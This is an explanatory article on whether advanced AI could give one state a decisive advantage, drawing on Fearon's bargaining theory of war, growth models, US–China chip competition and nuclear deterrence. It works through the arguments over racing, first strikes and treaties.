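# Advanced AI and war between states: power, the chance of conflict, and what states would fight over

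## How disputes between states become wars, and where AI comes in

Governments quarrel over land, security, influence and the rules of trade. They resolve most of these disputes by talking or trading favours, or they live with them, but a few end in war. Researchers in international relations now ask whether a lead in AI would let one state impose its aims on others, whether the economic and military changes that AI brings will make wars more or less frequent, and whether states will fight over AI chips, data centres and models. Work on AI and war has grown since 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*. Almost all of this work concerns war between great powers, as *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out.

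### Why war is a puzzle

Any forecast about AI and war rests on some idea of why states fight. Several writers on AI take theirs from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts from the fact that everyone who takes part in a war suffers losses. Suppose two states fight over a province and one ends up with two-thirds of it. Both would have done better to agree on that division beforehand and keep the soldiers, money and cities they lost in the war. Leaders know in advance that fighting will bring losses, so Fearon asks why they fail to reach such a deal.

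Some common explanations of war do not solve the puzzle of why states fight when they could settle a dispute with smaller losses. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of the neorealist school of international relations, wrote that wars occur because nothing prevents them, since no world government stands above states to punish the use of force. That explains why states are free to fight, but not why they choose to. Another common explanation is that states fight when each expects to gain more than it loses, but simple arithmetic shows why this is also inadequate.

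Suppose states A and B both want a good whose total value is 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Whoever wins, fighting also causes A a loss of a and B a loss of b, measured on the same scale as the good. A's expected value from fighting is p − a, so it should refuse any deal that gives it less. B's expected value is 1 − p − b. Since B keeps whatever A does not get, B should accept any deal in which A's share is no more than p + b. Both states therefore prefer any share for A between p − a and p + b to a war. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width, a + b, equals their combined losses from war.

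Suppose p is 0.6, a is 0.1 and b is 0.15. A's expected return from war is then 0.5 and B's is 0.25. Both figures are positive, so both governments could conclude that fighting is worthwhile. But the two returns add up to only 0.75, while a peaceful division distributes the full 1. Any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 of the good leaves both better off than war would.

If AI gives A better weapons or better intelligence, and A's chance of victory rises to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.95. If A held 0.6 of the good under the old balance, it now has a reason to threaten war, because it can expect 0.7 from fighting, and B does better to hand over another tenth than to resist. This is coercion, in which A gets B to act by threatening harm, and it leaves B worse off. But the range is as wide as before, and a settlement that both prefer to fighting is still available, so A's greater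 strength need not make war more likely.

The result holds under three fairly mild conditions. Leaders must accept that there is one true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it exactly. They must not prefer a coin toss for all of the good to half of it for certain, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. The good must also be divisible. If states fight even though these conditions hold, something has kept them from finding a deal inside the range or from trusting that it would last.

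### Why bargaining fails

Leaders know things about their own armies and their own resolve that their rivals do not. Suppose state A's leaders put their chance of winning at 0.8, while state B's leaders put A's chance at 0.5. Allowing for the losses each side expects from fighting, A will insist on at least 0.7 of the good and B will concede at most 0.65, so no deal satisfies both. In principle the two governments could share what they know and agree on an estimate, but each has a motive to mislead the other. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders felt almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even if his forces attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew its own untested army far better than any European did. It could not use this knowledge in the negotiations, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast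 and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it.

Doubt about a rival's willingness to fight can also lead to war, even when both sides agree on the odds. If p is again 0.6 and A cannot tell whether a war would cost B 0.05 or 0.25, A can safely demand 0.65, because B would accept it in either case. B would accept a demand for 0.85 only if its costs were high. Otherwise it would fight, leaving A with an expected 0.5. If A thinks the two costs are equally likely, demanding 0.85 is worth 0.675 on average, more than the safe 0.65, so a cool-headed government would accept a 50% chance of war to make that demand.

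B cannot solve the problem by announcing that its costs are low, since a B with high costs would announce the same thing. In July 1914 Germany's secretary of state expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and German leaders discounted Russian warnings that turned out to be sincere. B is more convincing when it does something that a B with high costs would be less willing to do. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and staking a leader's standing at home. Such steps can also bring on the war.

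Another obstacle remains even when both governments know everything, because no court can make a state keep its side of a bargain. This is a commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. States are in that position when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and only 0.45 if B does. A will now keep the peace only if its share is at least 0.65, and B only if A's share is at most 0.6. Both would still prefer many settlements to a war, but under each of them at least one side would do better by a surprise attack.

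He thinks this extreme case is rare. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks first-strike advantages do most of their harm by narrowing the bargaining range, which leaves less room for error when secrets or goods that are hard to divide are already causing trouble.

Commitment problems also arise when the balance of power is shifting. A rising state cannot bind itself to keep its demands modest once it is strong, so its rival may prefer to fight a preventive war now. The same problem arises when states dispute something that would give its owner more power. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, largely because it believed he would use them to press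 for more, and the Winter War followed.

The last reason is that some goods are hard to divide. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold at a time. Fearon finds this the least persuasive of his explanations, because governments can usually add money or concessions on other matters until both sides accept the division. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and considered buying Cuba in 1898 to avoid a war over it. When a good seems impossible to split, Fearon suspects that domestic politics is preventing a compromise.

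Fearon also deliberately left a good deal out of the model, which treats each state as one person who reasons well. Real leaders may enjoy a war's benefits while soldiers and citizens bear its costs, and he considers such cases very important in practice. A ruler who bears none of the cost has an a of zero, which shrinks the range from that side. Pride and wishful thinking matter too. The historian Geoffrey Blainey attributed mutual confidence before wars to national moods with no basis in fact. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders took a rival's stubbornness in a crisis as evidence that its army was stronger than they had thought, though rational leaders with imperfect information should do this all the time. This suggests that misjudging a complicated world may cause more wars than well-kept secrets do.

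*War Is in the Error Term* makes a more technical criticism, arguing that the conditions in Fearon's theory are necessary for war but not sufficient. Two disputes can involve the same secrets and the same temptations, yet only one turns violent, and explaining why that one did is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon had already granted a related point. Secrecy and the lack of a world government are permanent features of international politics, so the explanation for why one dispute ends in war and another does not has to come from things that vary.

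### What AI could change

AI could change five of the things that vary.

1. The odds of victory. A rise in p shifts the range and so changes who gets what. AI could also widen or close the gap between attacking first and attacking second, and that gap bears directly on whether peace holds.

2. How fast the odds move. The model above covers a single moment and has no clock in it. If A's chance climbs from 0.6 to 0.8 over thirty years, the two governments can adjust the terms as they go. If it climbs in one year, B faces a sudden loss and has a reason to fight before it happens.

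3. The costs of fighting. Suppose machines replace soldiers and a war costs each side half as much as before. With p at 0.6 the range shrinks from 0.5–0.75 to 0.55–0.675, so cheaper war leaves less room for a deal. Nuclear retaliation works in the opposite direction, since it makes almost any settlement better than fighting.

4. What each side knows. Oscar Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, notes that satellites can help outsiders estimate the size of a rival's data centres but cannot show them which algorithms run inside. He expects the problem to grow as developers keep their best models in-house for longer, though a few well-placed spies would ease it. Intentions are hidden as well. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) turns one of Fearon's signalling games around: a state close to overwhelming superiority in AI tries to convince its rival that it would *not* use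 the advantage, and the rival must decide whether to believe this or to attack first.

5. What the good is worth. Costs count only in relation to the stakes. If AI doubles the value of a province or a factory and a war would be as destructive as before, then a and b both halve, and the range narrows exactly as it does when war gets cheaper. If AI makes some piece of land matter less, the range widens.

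These quantities interact, and within the same few years AI could reduce one side's losses from a war, raise the value of the prize and leave the other side uncertain. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* has its own list of factors, including the quality of information, the spread of capabilities to more actors, shorter time for decisions and the erosion of norms. Shorter decision time has no symbol in the model, but it affects what leaders know, because they have less time to check a report, and how much they fear a surprise attack. The model does not account for norms at all.

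### What states contest, and the vocabulary of AI

The good in the model stands for a contested goal, something that two or more states want and cannot all have in full. Territory is the classic case, and Fearon thinks it is probably the main issue over which states fight. The most dangerous current example is Taiwan, a democratically governed island that the Chinese government considers part of its territory. The Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported in *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin* (2026) that Xi Jinping, at his November 2026 meeting with Donald Trump, warned of serious turbulence in relations if the United States mishandled the issue.

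The survival of a regime can also be at stake. Austrian and German leaders before 1914 feared that a stronger Russia would stir up the Balkans until the Habsburg empire collapsed from within. Governments also compete for less tangible goals, such as influence over third countries. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July. Governments compete over technical standards too, the shared specifications that products and safety tests must meet, because whoever writes them shapes the market for everyone else. Adam Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that the leading AI companies could set technical and safety standards before governments do, and could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over an issue such as taxation.

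AI gives states new things they might fight over, namely compute, data and model weights. Compute means the chips, data centres and electric power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Data means the text, images, recordings and other records from which a system learns. Training uses both to produce model weights, the long list of numbers that makes up a finished model. A data centre is a large building at a known address, so an enemy can bomb or blockade it. Weights, however, are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model.

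Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people on most mental tasks, though writers disagree about which tasks count and how well a system must do them. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. Segal defines it more strictly, as a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields. In September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would refer to AI in general as "super intelligence" or "SI", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. An American official who says "SI" may therefore mean any AI system.

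### AI and the rivalry between the United States and China in December 2026

American companies lead in AI, and armed forces already use their products. Segal reports that Anthropic's Claude supported US military operations in Iran while the Pentagon was in open dispute with the company. Many leaders of the top laboratories believe that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving with scale, though other researchers doubt it. Computing power is the clearest measure of the American advantage. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI chip cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. Chinese factories still cannot make enough advanced chips for the country's own developers, according to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*. Smuggling covers some of the shortfall. Prospect's *Jensen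 Huang* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that up to a third of China's AI computing power may depend on smuggled American chips. Chinese firms are also moving to domestic hardware. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's.

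The United States and China are negotiating while putting economic pressure on each other. The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and on 16 November 2026 it issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips in other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, with a trade truce due to expire in January, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A week later, China had not carried out the threat and had extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that give it leverage of its own. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) describes China as waiting to see how strictly the Americans enforce the new rules. Trump and Xi have met three times this year and agreed to hold a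 regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. After the November meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this promise. The two governments still distrust each other. When leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic called in September for slower AI development, both governments rejected the idea. Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", while Chinese officials saw an American attempt to lock in dominance, according to an analyst in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

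## The view that a lead in AI would be decisive and invite attack

Some researchers, and several people who run AI companies, think Trump's slogan is close to literally true. They believe the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a view that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, he defined it as technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. People who want their own country to win seldom use the phrase. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes instead of "robust military superiority".

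On this view, AI speeds up AI research, so a lead of months grows into a gap that would once have taken years to open. The leader uses this gap to build better weapons and a far larger economy, and can then overrule all other states. Rivals foresee this and have reason to attack before it happens.

Many who hold this view expect AGI soon. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025), Negele, Juijn and colleagues define AGI as systems that match people at most economically useful cognitive work. They consider it plausible between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier, and agree that it could fundamentally change which countries hold economic and military power.

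### From a small lead to a large one

AI already does part of the work of building AI. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on its progress towards AI that improves itself, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called this arguably more important than the company's disputes with the US government.

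Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish AI that helps human researchers from AI that does research entirely by itself. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, which on paper is the work of a million researchers. They assume only a tenfold speed-up, which would still fit a decade of AI progress into one year. If each improvement makes the next one come sooner and progress does not level off, the result is an intelligence explosion. Experiments need chips and electricity, which could slow the process, though supporters of the idea expect AI to ease these limits by designing faster chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI experts gave at least even odds that technology would advance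 over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

When AI research speeds up, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger lead in capability. Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart. At today's pace, the follower lacks half a year of progress. Once research runs ten times as fast, the same delay amounts to five years of progress at today's pace. The follower catches up if progress levels off or if it steals the leader's work.

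Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the leader can also lengthen its lead over time. A company with more compute can run more experiments, so it finds better algorithms, and its better models then help to build their successors. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing performance in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, so that China would match that year's American models only in 2029 or 2030. It also thinks a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks of its appearance. The company rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, because it expects the contest to continue and the lead to need constant protection.

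So far the lead has not grown that large. Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It says the lead is not larger because of smuggled chips, data centres that Chinese firms rent abroad, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Its forecast depends on governments closing all these channels. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the restrictions it asks for, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

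In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner extended the argument from a lead in research to a lead in weapons. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had dug in, but the American-led coalition beat it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits a technical lead of 20 to 30 years in areas such as guided munitions, sensors and tank sights. He argues that if superintelligence compresses a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to 20 to 30 years at the earlier pace.

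By the same arithmetic, a lead of three months amounts to only two and a half years, well short of the Gulf War gap. Aschenbrenner's further claim that a lead of mere months could be decisive therefore depends on a much faster jump, from roughly human-level to far superhuman systems within those months. The Gulf War analogy is also weaker than it looks, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition had already built and deployed its better weapons, whereas a state with a research lead would still have to manufacture them.

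One objection is that people have said this about many earlier weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that a state that falls behind in one or two technologies, such as stealth or hypersonic missiles, can make up for it elsewhere, but superintelligence would improve all military technologies together. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point, describing superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation. This is a good answer to anyone who treats AI as one more weapon, but it does not show that the leader would keep its inventions to itself. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive, but still conclude that a gradual improvement would probably not be, because other states would keep up with projects of their own or see the danger in time to interfere.

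### The growth argument

A country could also become dominant by growing much faster than everyone else. Suppose a country with 25 per cent of world output doubles its output every year because machines do most of the work, while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent a year. If world output starts at 100 units, after three years the country produces 200 units and the rest of the world 82, so its share is 71 per cent. After five years it produces 800 units against 87, or 90 per cent. The table gives the leader's share under this assumption and two others.

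| Years | Leader doubles yearly, rest grow 3% | Leader grows 30% a year, rest grow 3% | Leader doubles yearly, rest copy it after two years and double too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 39% | 30% | 39% |
| 3 | 71% | 40% | 56% |
| 5 | 90% | 52% | 56% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 77% | 56% |

The 30 per cent in the third column is the threshold for explosive growth of the world economy used in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021). Aschenbrenner expected growth in the tens of per cent a year and thought the leader would far surpass the others within at most a decade. At 30 per cent a year that would happen within a decade, but after five years the leader would have only about half of world output.

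Doubling every year is a demanding assumption. An economy 32 times as large needs roughly 32 times the electricity, raw materials and factories, unless AI finds ways to use less of them. Aschenbrenner himself pointed out that American generating capacity had stayed roughly flat for a decade, while China had built about as much new capacity as the United States had in total. The country must also reach that growth rate in the first year and keep buying materials from the countries it is leaving behind, without any of them copying its technology.

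*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, works through these conditions, though its author calls the conclusions tentative. The basic idea is that once AI can replace workers, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so growth gets faster as the economy gets bigger. In the simplest version, output at time t is Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate is then k times current output, so an economy three times as large grows three times as fast. If a bloc starts with 75 units of output and a country with 25, the country has reached only 37.5 when the formula gives the bloc infinite output. No real economy can reach infinite output, so the formula can apply only until physical limits take hold.

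In this model the country with 25 per cent of world output loses, because the others can trade among themselves and outgrow it. The first calculation gave the opposite answer because it assumed that only the leader had the technology, whereas here everyone gets it at once. Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output at the start. The United States and its allies together already produce that much, and the United States alone might reach it during a head start. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a comparable rise, nearly the same as three yearly doublings, would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

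Even a dominant economy cannot easily cut itself off from trade. No country can make advanced chips alone, and Forethought imagines output temporarily falling to a third of its previous level if trade stopped suddenly. It thinks the leading country might accept this, since an economy that doubles every year would soon recover.

Forethought finds copying the hardest objection to answer. Countries that are behind can take apart a robot or train their models on the outputs of a better one. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers and machines are there. If an American AI teaches a German factory to build robots, the robots will be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make Americans richer. Forethought thinks a bloc of allies might do so to exclude authoritarian countries, or a small group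 might after a coup. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks would become rare once AI systems did the research, because there would be no human employees to recruit as spies. Even if that protected the laboratory, buyers could still take robots apart to copy them.

Forethought estimates that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI, the pace used in the first calculation, but notes that most economists expect no large acceleration in growth. A leader could perhaps make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop any of this.

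### From capability to control

A state with 90 per cent of world output would still need a way to make other states obey. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military lead. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its enemies but leave nuclear deterrence intact, while a "strategic monopoly" would also overcome their nuclear weapons. Only a strategic monopoly would be decisive against China, Russia or the United States, because each can destroy the leader's cities in reply to an attack as long as enough of its nuclear weapons would survive. This ability is called a secure second strike.

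The evidence is strongest for cyber operations. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. After Firefox's developers got access to the model, they fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. This is evidence that AI finds flaws quickly, but the developers were using it for defence. Aschenbrenner's claim that hacking could shut down an entire military goes much further than this evidence, and he does not explain how an attacker would reach weapons that are not connected to any network.

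If robots build factories that build more robots, the leader can make billions of drones, and the growth calculation shows how large its production advantage might become. According to Anthropic, Chinese forces are already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Aschenbrenner claims that millions of mouse-sized drones could slip into a country and disable its nuclear forces, but he does not explain how they would travel, find power or get into a silo.

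The claim about submarines also rests on assertion. Aschenbrenner writes one sentence claiming that better sensors and analysis would find even the quietest boats, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI might make the ocean "transparent". Neither says which signals the sensors would pick up, or from how far away. This gap matters because submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy.

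Missile defence gets a little more support. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders stopped 99 per cent of 300 missiles, and imagines factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. But a 99 per cent success rate still let three missiles through, and three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities, so a defence against nuclear attack would have to be almost perfect. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that the United States spent heavily on such a shield during the Cold War and failed to build one. Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear force, whether by tracking or interception.

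Persuasion is the least developed of the routes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open, as a question for research, whether a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage through propaganda and manipulation alone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and others, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Evidence that AI can persuade individuals does not show that it could make a rival government surrender.

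### Why rivals would have reason to act first

Even without proof, rivals have a reason to attack if they fear that one of these routes might work. In Fearon's model, a fast and lasting shift in the odds of winning a war creates a commitment problem. In the earlier example, A wins a war with probability 0.6 and B can expect 0.25 from fighting. Suppose A is a year away from a superintelligence that would raise its probability of winning to 0.95. From then on, A could expect 0.85 from fighting after war losses of 0.1, so it would accept no less than 0.85 of the good, leaving B at most 0.15.

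A could try to prevent a war by giving B everything for the remaining year. If the war's outcome and damage are lasting, B would get 0.25 every year from war, and 1 this year and 0.15 every later year from peace. War is the better choice for B if it looks at least nine years ahead.

Aschenbrenner wrote that incentives to strike first would be "tremendous", because there would be only a short time to disable an enemy's data centres before its lead became permanent. Katzke and Futerman use this danger to argue against racing. They say a state could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. The first is that its rivals do not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The second is that the state hides its project, which is unlikely to work with data centres and power use on that scale. The third is that its rivals expect to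 win, but then the race is so close that no margin remains for safety. Good security makes the problem worse in one way, because a rival that cannot steal the technology has more reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues add that racing could cause war even if nobody gains a decisive lead. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so two sides could each believe they would win. A race would also raise tension over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and push armed forces to automate, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis.

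They present war as a risk but give reasons it might not happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again, especially if a rival's AI were visibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Their argument is strongest if both sides can clearly see that power is shifting, but no one knows whether they would.

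### Whether to race

All these writers treat the gains from leading in AI as possibly enormous, although Katzke and Futerman grant this only for the sake of argument and Rendall and colleagues think the effects are very hard to predict. They disagree about how a government should respond.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win by a healthy margin, say two years, so that it can use part of the lead to make AI safe. Once its victory was certain, it would offer China and others a share of superintelligence's peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference if they accepted limits on the technology. He is also an AI investor (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). Rendall and colleagues object that the plan requires China to do nothing while the United States builds the means to overpower it. It also requires a US government that cares about safety, and they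 see little sign of one. The promise of non-interference also faces the commitment problem, since China would have to trust it after losing the power to enforce it.

Anthropic also wants a large lead, partly because it thinks a close race would put pressure on Chinese and American companies to release models before testing them properly. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that almost nothing would stop two evenly matched countries from pushing on, because the economic and military value would be so great. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a bid for monopoly because they expect rivals to sabotage it.

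Katzke and Futerman favour an agreement not to build superintelligence. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing but would race if it expected the other to. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing only 1. They show that distrust could still start a race. The United States, for example, might see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formal model to reach a similar conclusion, that a moratorium serves a state's own interest under certain conditions. Opponents of a moratorium include the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that stopping alone would give China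 an enormous advantage.

Much therefore depends on whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that it is, and think that American talk of a race could push it into one. Aschenbrenner, however, advised planning for an all-out Chinese effort because he expected China's leaders to recognize the stakes as AI improved.

The remaining disagreement is about cheating on a safety treaty. Aschenbrenner calls such a treaty fanciful, since a state that secretly broke it could gain a decisive lead within months. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors could find a superintelligence project because it would be large and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Their argument is more plausible while training needs giant data centres. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence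 on widely available hardware, which would leave inspectors with much less to look for.

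## The view that nuclear weapons and slow adoption limit what AI can win

Other researchers doubt that a lead in AI would let one state overrule all the rest. Some point out that China, Russia and the United States could still destroy an enemy's cities with nuclear weapons. Others point out that armies and economies take years to absorb a new technology. James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why war is a puzzle, makes the nuclear argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He uses "AGI" loosely, for anything from today's language models to superintelligence, so his argument depends little on which kind of AI arrives or when.

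### An auction in risk

For most of history, an army had to defeat the enemy's forces before it could do as it liked with the enemy's civilians. The strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1966 that nuclear weapons removed that step. A state with a secure second strike can destroy its enemy's cities even while it is losing on the battlefield.

Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half the population of South Korea, 7 per cent of that of the United States and 2 per cent of China's, and a far smaller economy than any of them. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. The United States now has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but an invasion would still not be safe, and Kim Jong Un has not stopped building nuclear weapons. Fearon infers that an economic boom driven by AI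 would not make an invasion safe either, because it would pay for more tanks and drones, which North Korea no longer needs to match to protect itself.

North Korea is good evidence that a weak nuclear state can resist pressure, but weaker evidence that nuclear weapons are the only reason. It could also do terrible damage to Seoul with conventional missiles, as Fearon notes, and nobody invaded it in the five decades between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006.

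Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 units in a nuclear war. State A would gain 10 units by overthrowing B's government, and B's rulers would lose 100. B's rulers would accept up to a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war rather than give in, since 10 per cent of 1,000 is 100. A should give up once the risk passes about 1 per cent, and better drones would not change either limit.

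If AI cut the loss A expected from a nuclear war from 1,000 to 100, A would raise its bid to a risk of about 9 per cent, and B would lose most of its advantage. A defence that still let several cities burn could therefore matter in a crisis, even though no sane government would want to test it. The auction could also still end in war. Fearon thinks the danger of a nuclear exchange grows with how much both sides care about the issue, as they did over Berlin and Cuba and might over Taiwan.

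### Destroying the weapons before launch

A state could escape the auction altogether only if AI let it destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them, or stop nearly everything the rival fired. Strategists call an attack on nuclear forces "counterforce", and they call it a "splendid first strike" if it leaves the enemy with nothing to fire back.

A disarming first strike would have to hit submarines, missile trucks, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Fearon counts thousands of steps that would all have to work, involving sensors, missiles and the people who run them. No government can rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy, even though engineers can test individual missiles. Because a first strike happens once, an AI couldn't learn to carry it out from experience, as it could with running a national air traffic system. Fearon therefore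 doubts that even a very capable AI could give a leader a reliable estimate of the chance of success.

An attacker that is very likely to destroy any given missile can still be unlikely to destroy them all. Suppose the defender has 200 missiles with one warhead each, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. The table also shows what happens if a missile defence stops 90 per cent of the surviving missiles, and if the defender has 1,000 missiles.

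| Chance of destroying each missile before launch | Missile defence | Chance that no warhead lands, 200 missiles | Chance that no warhead lands, 1,000 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 13% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | Stops 90% of survivors | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | Stops 90% of survivors | 98% | 90% |

The last row might tempt a reckless leader, but nobody could check the percentages that went into it. Failures would probably not be independent, since one wrong assumption about where submarines hide could leave dozens of missiles intact. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two researchers argue that a leader would have to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons while relying on untested abilities, and that the risk of failure would seem much more vivid than the uncertain benefits of winning.

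The defender would adapt in the meantime. Fearon lists decoys, warheads hidden on the seabed or in remote orbits, and warheads that its agents smuggle into the attacker's country in advance. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could use Lake Superior, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences.

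An attacker might find it easier to use hacking to cut the links between leaders and launch crews, or to damage the weapons themselves. Fearon expects any break in those links to be temporary, so the attacker would still need to follow up with bombing or a coup. States can also separate the systems from outside networks more strictly and add paper code tables to their encryption. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that the weapons are simple machines by modern standards and not connected to a network, though they accept that an AI might break into the systems that carry launch orders.

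Fearon makes one exception, for AI that could brainwash the officers who control the weapons or the country's leaders. He sees no answer to that, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among anyone's five biggest problems by then. He objects to debates in which one side may assume AI has any power that physics allows, because no policy could protect against every such power.

### Why more sensors may not find everything

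The hope of finding every missile rests on sensor fusion, the combining of satellite images, radar, sound and intercepted signals into one picture. American generals have expected a complete picture for decades. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force, Ronald Fogelman, predicted that early in the 21st century it would be possible to track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that such predictions fail for reasons that faster computers cannot fix. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of the book, describes two of these reasons.

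Data can be wrong because sensors break and enemies plant false reports, so an analyst needs a theory of which reports to ignore. More data cannot supply that theory, because the new reports may be just as doubtful.

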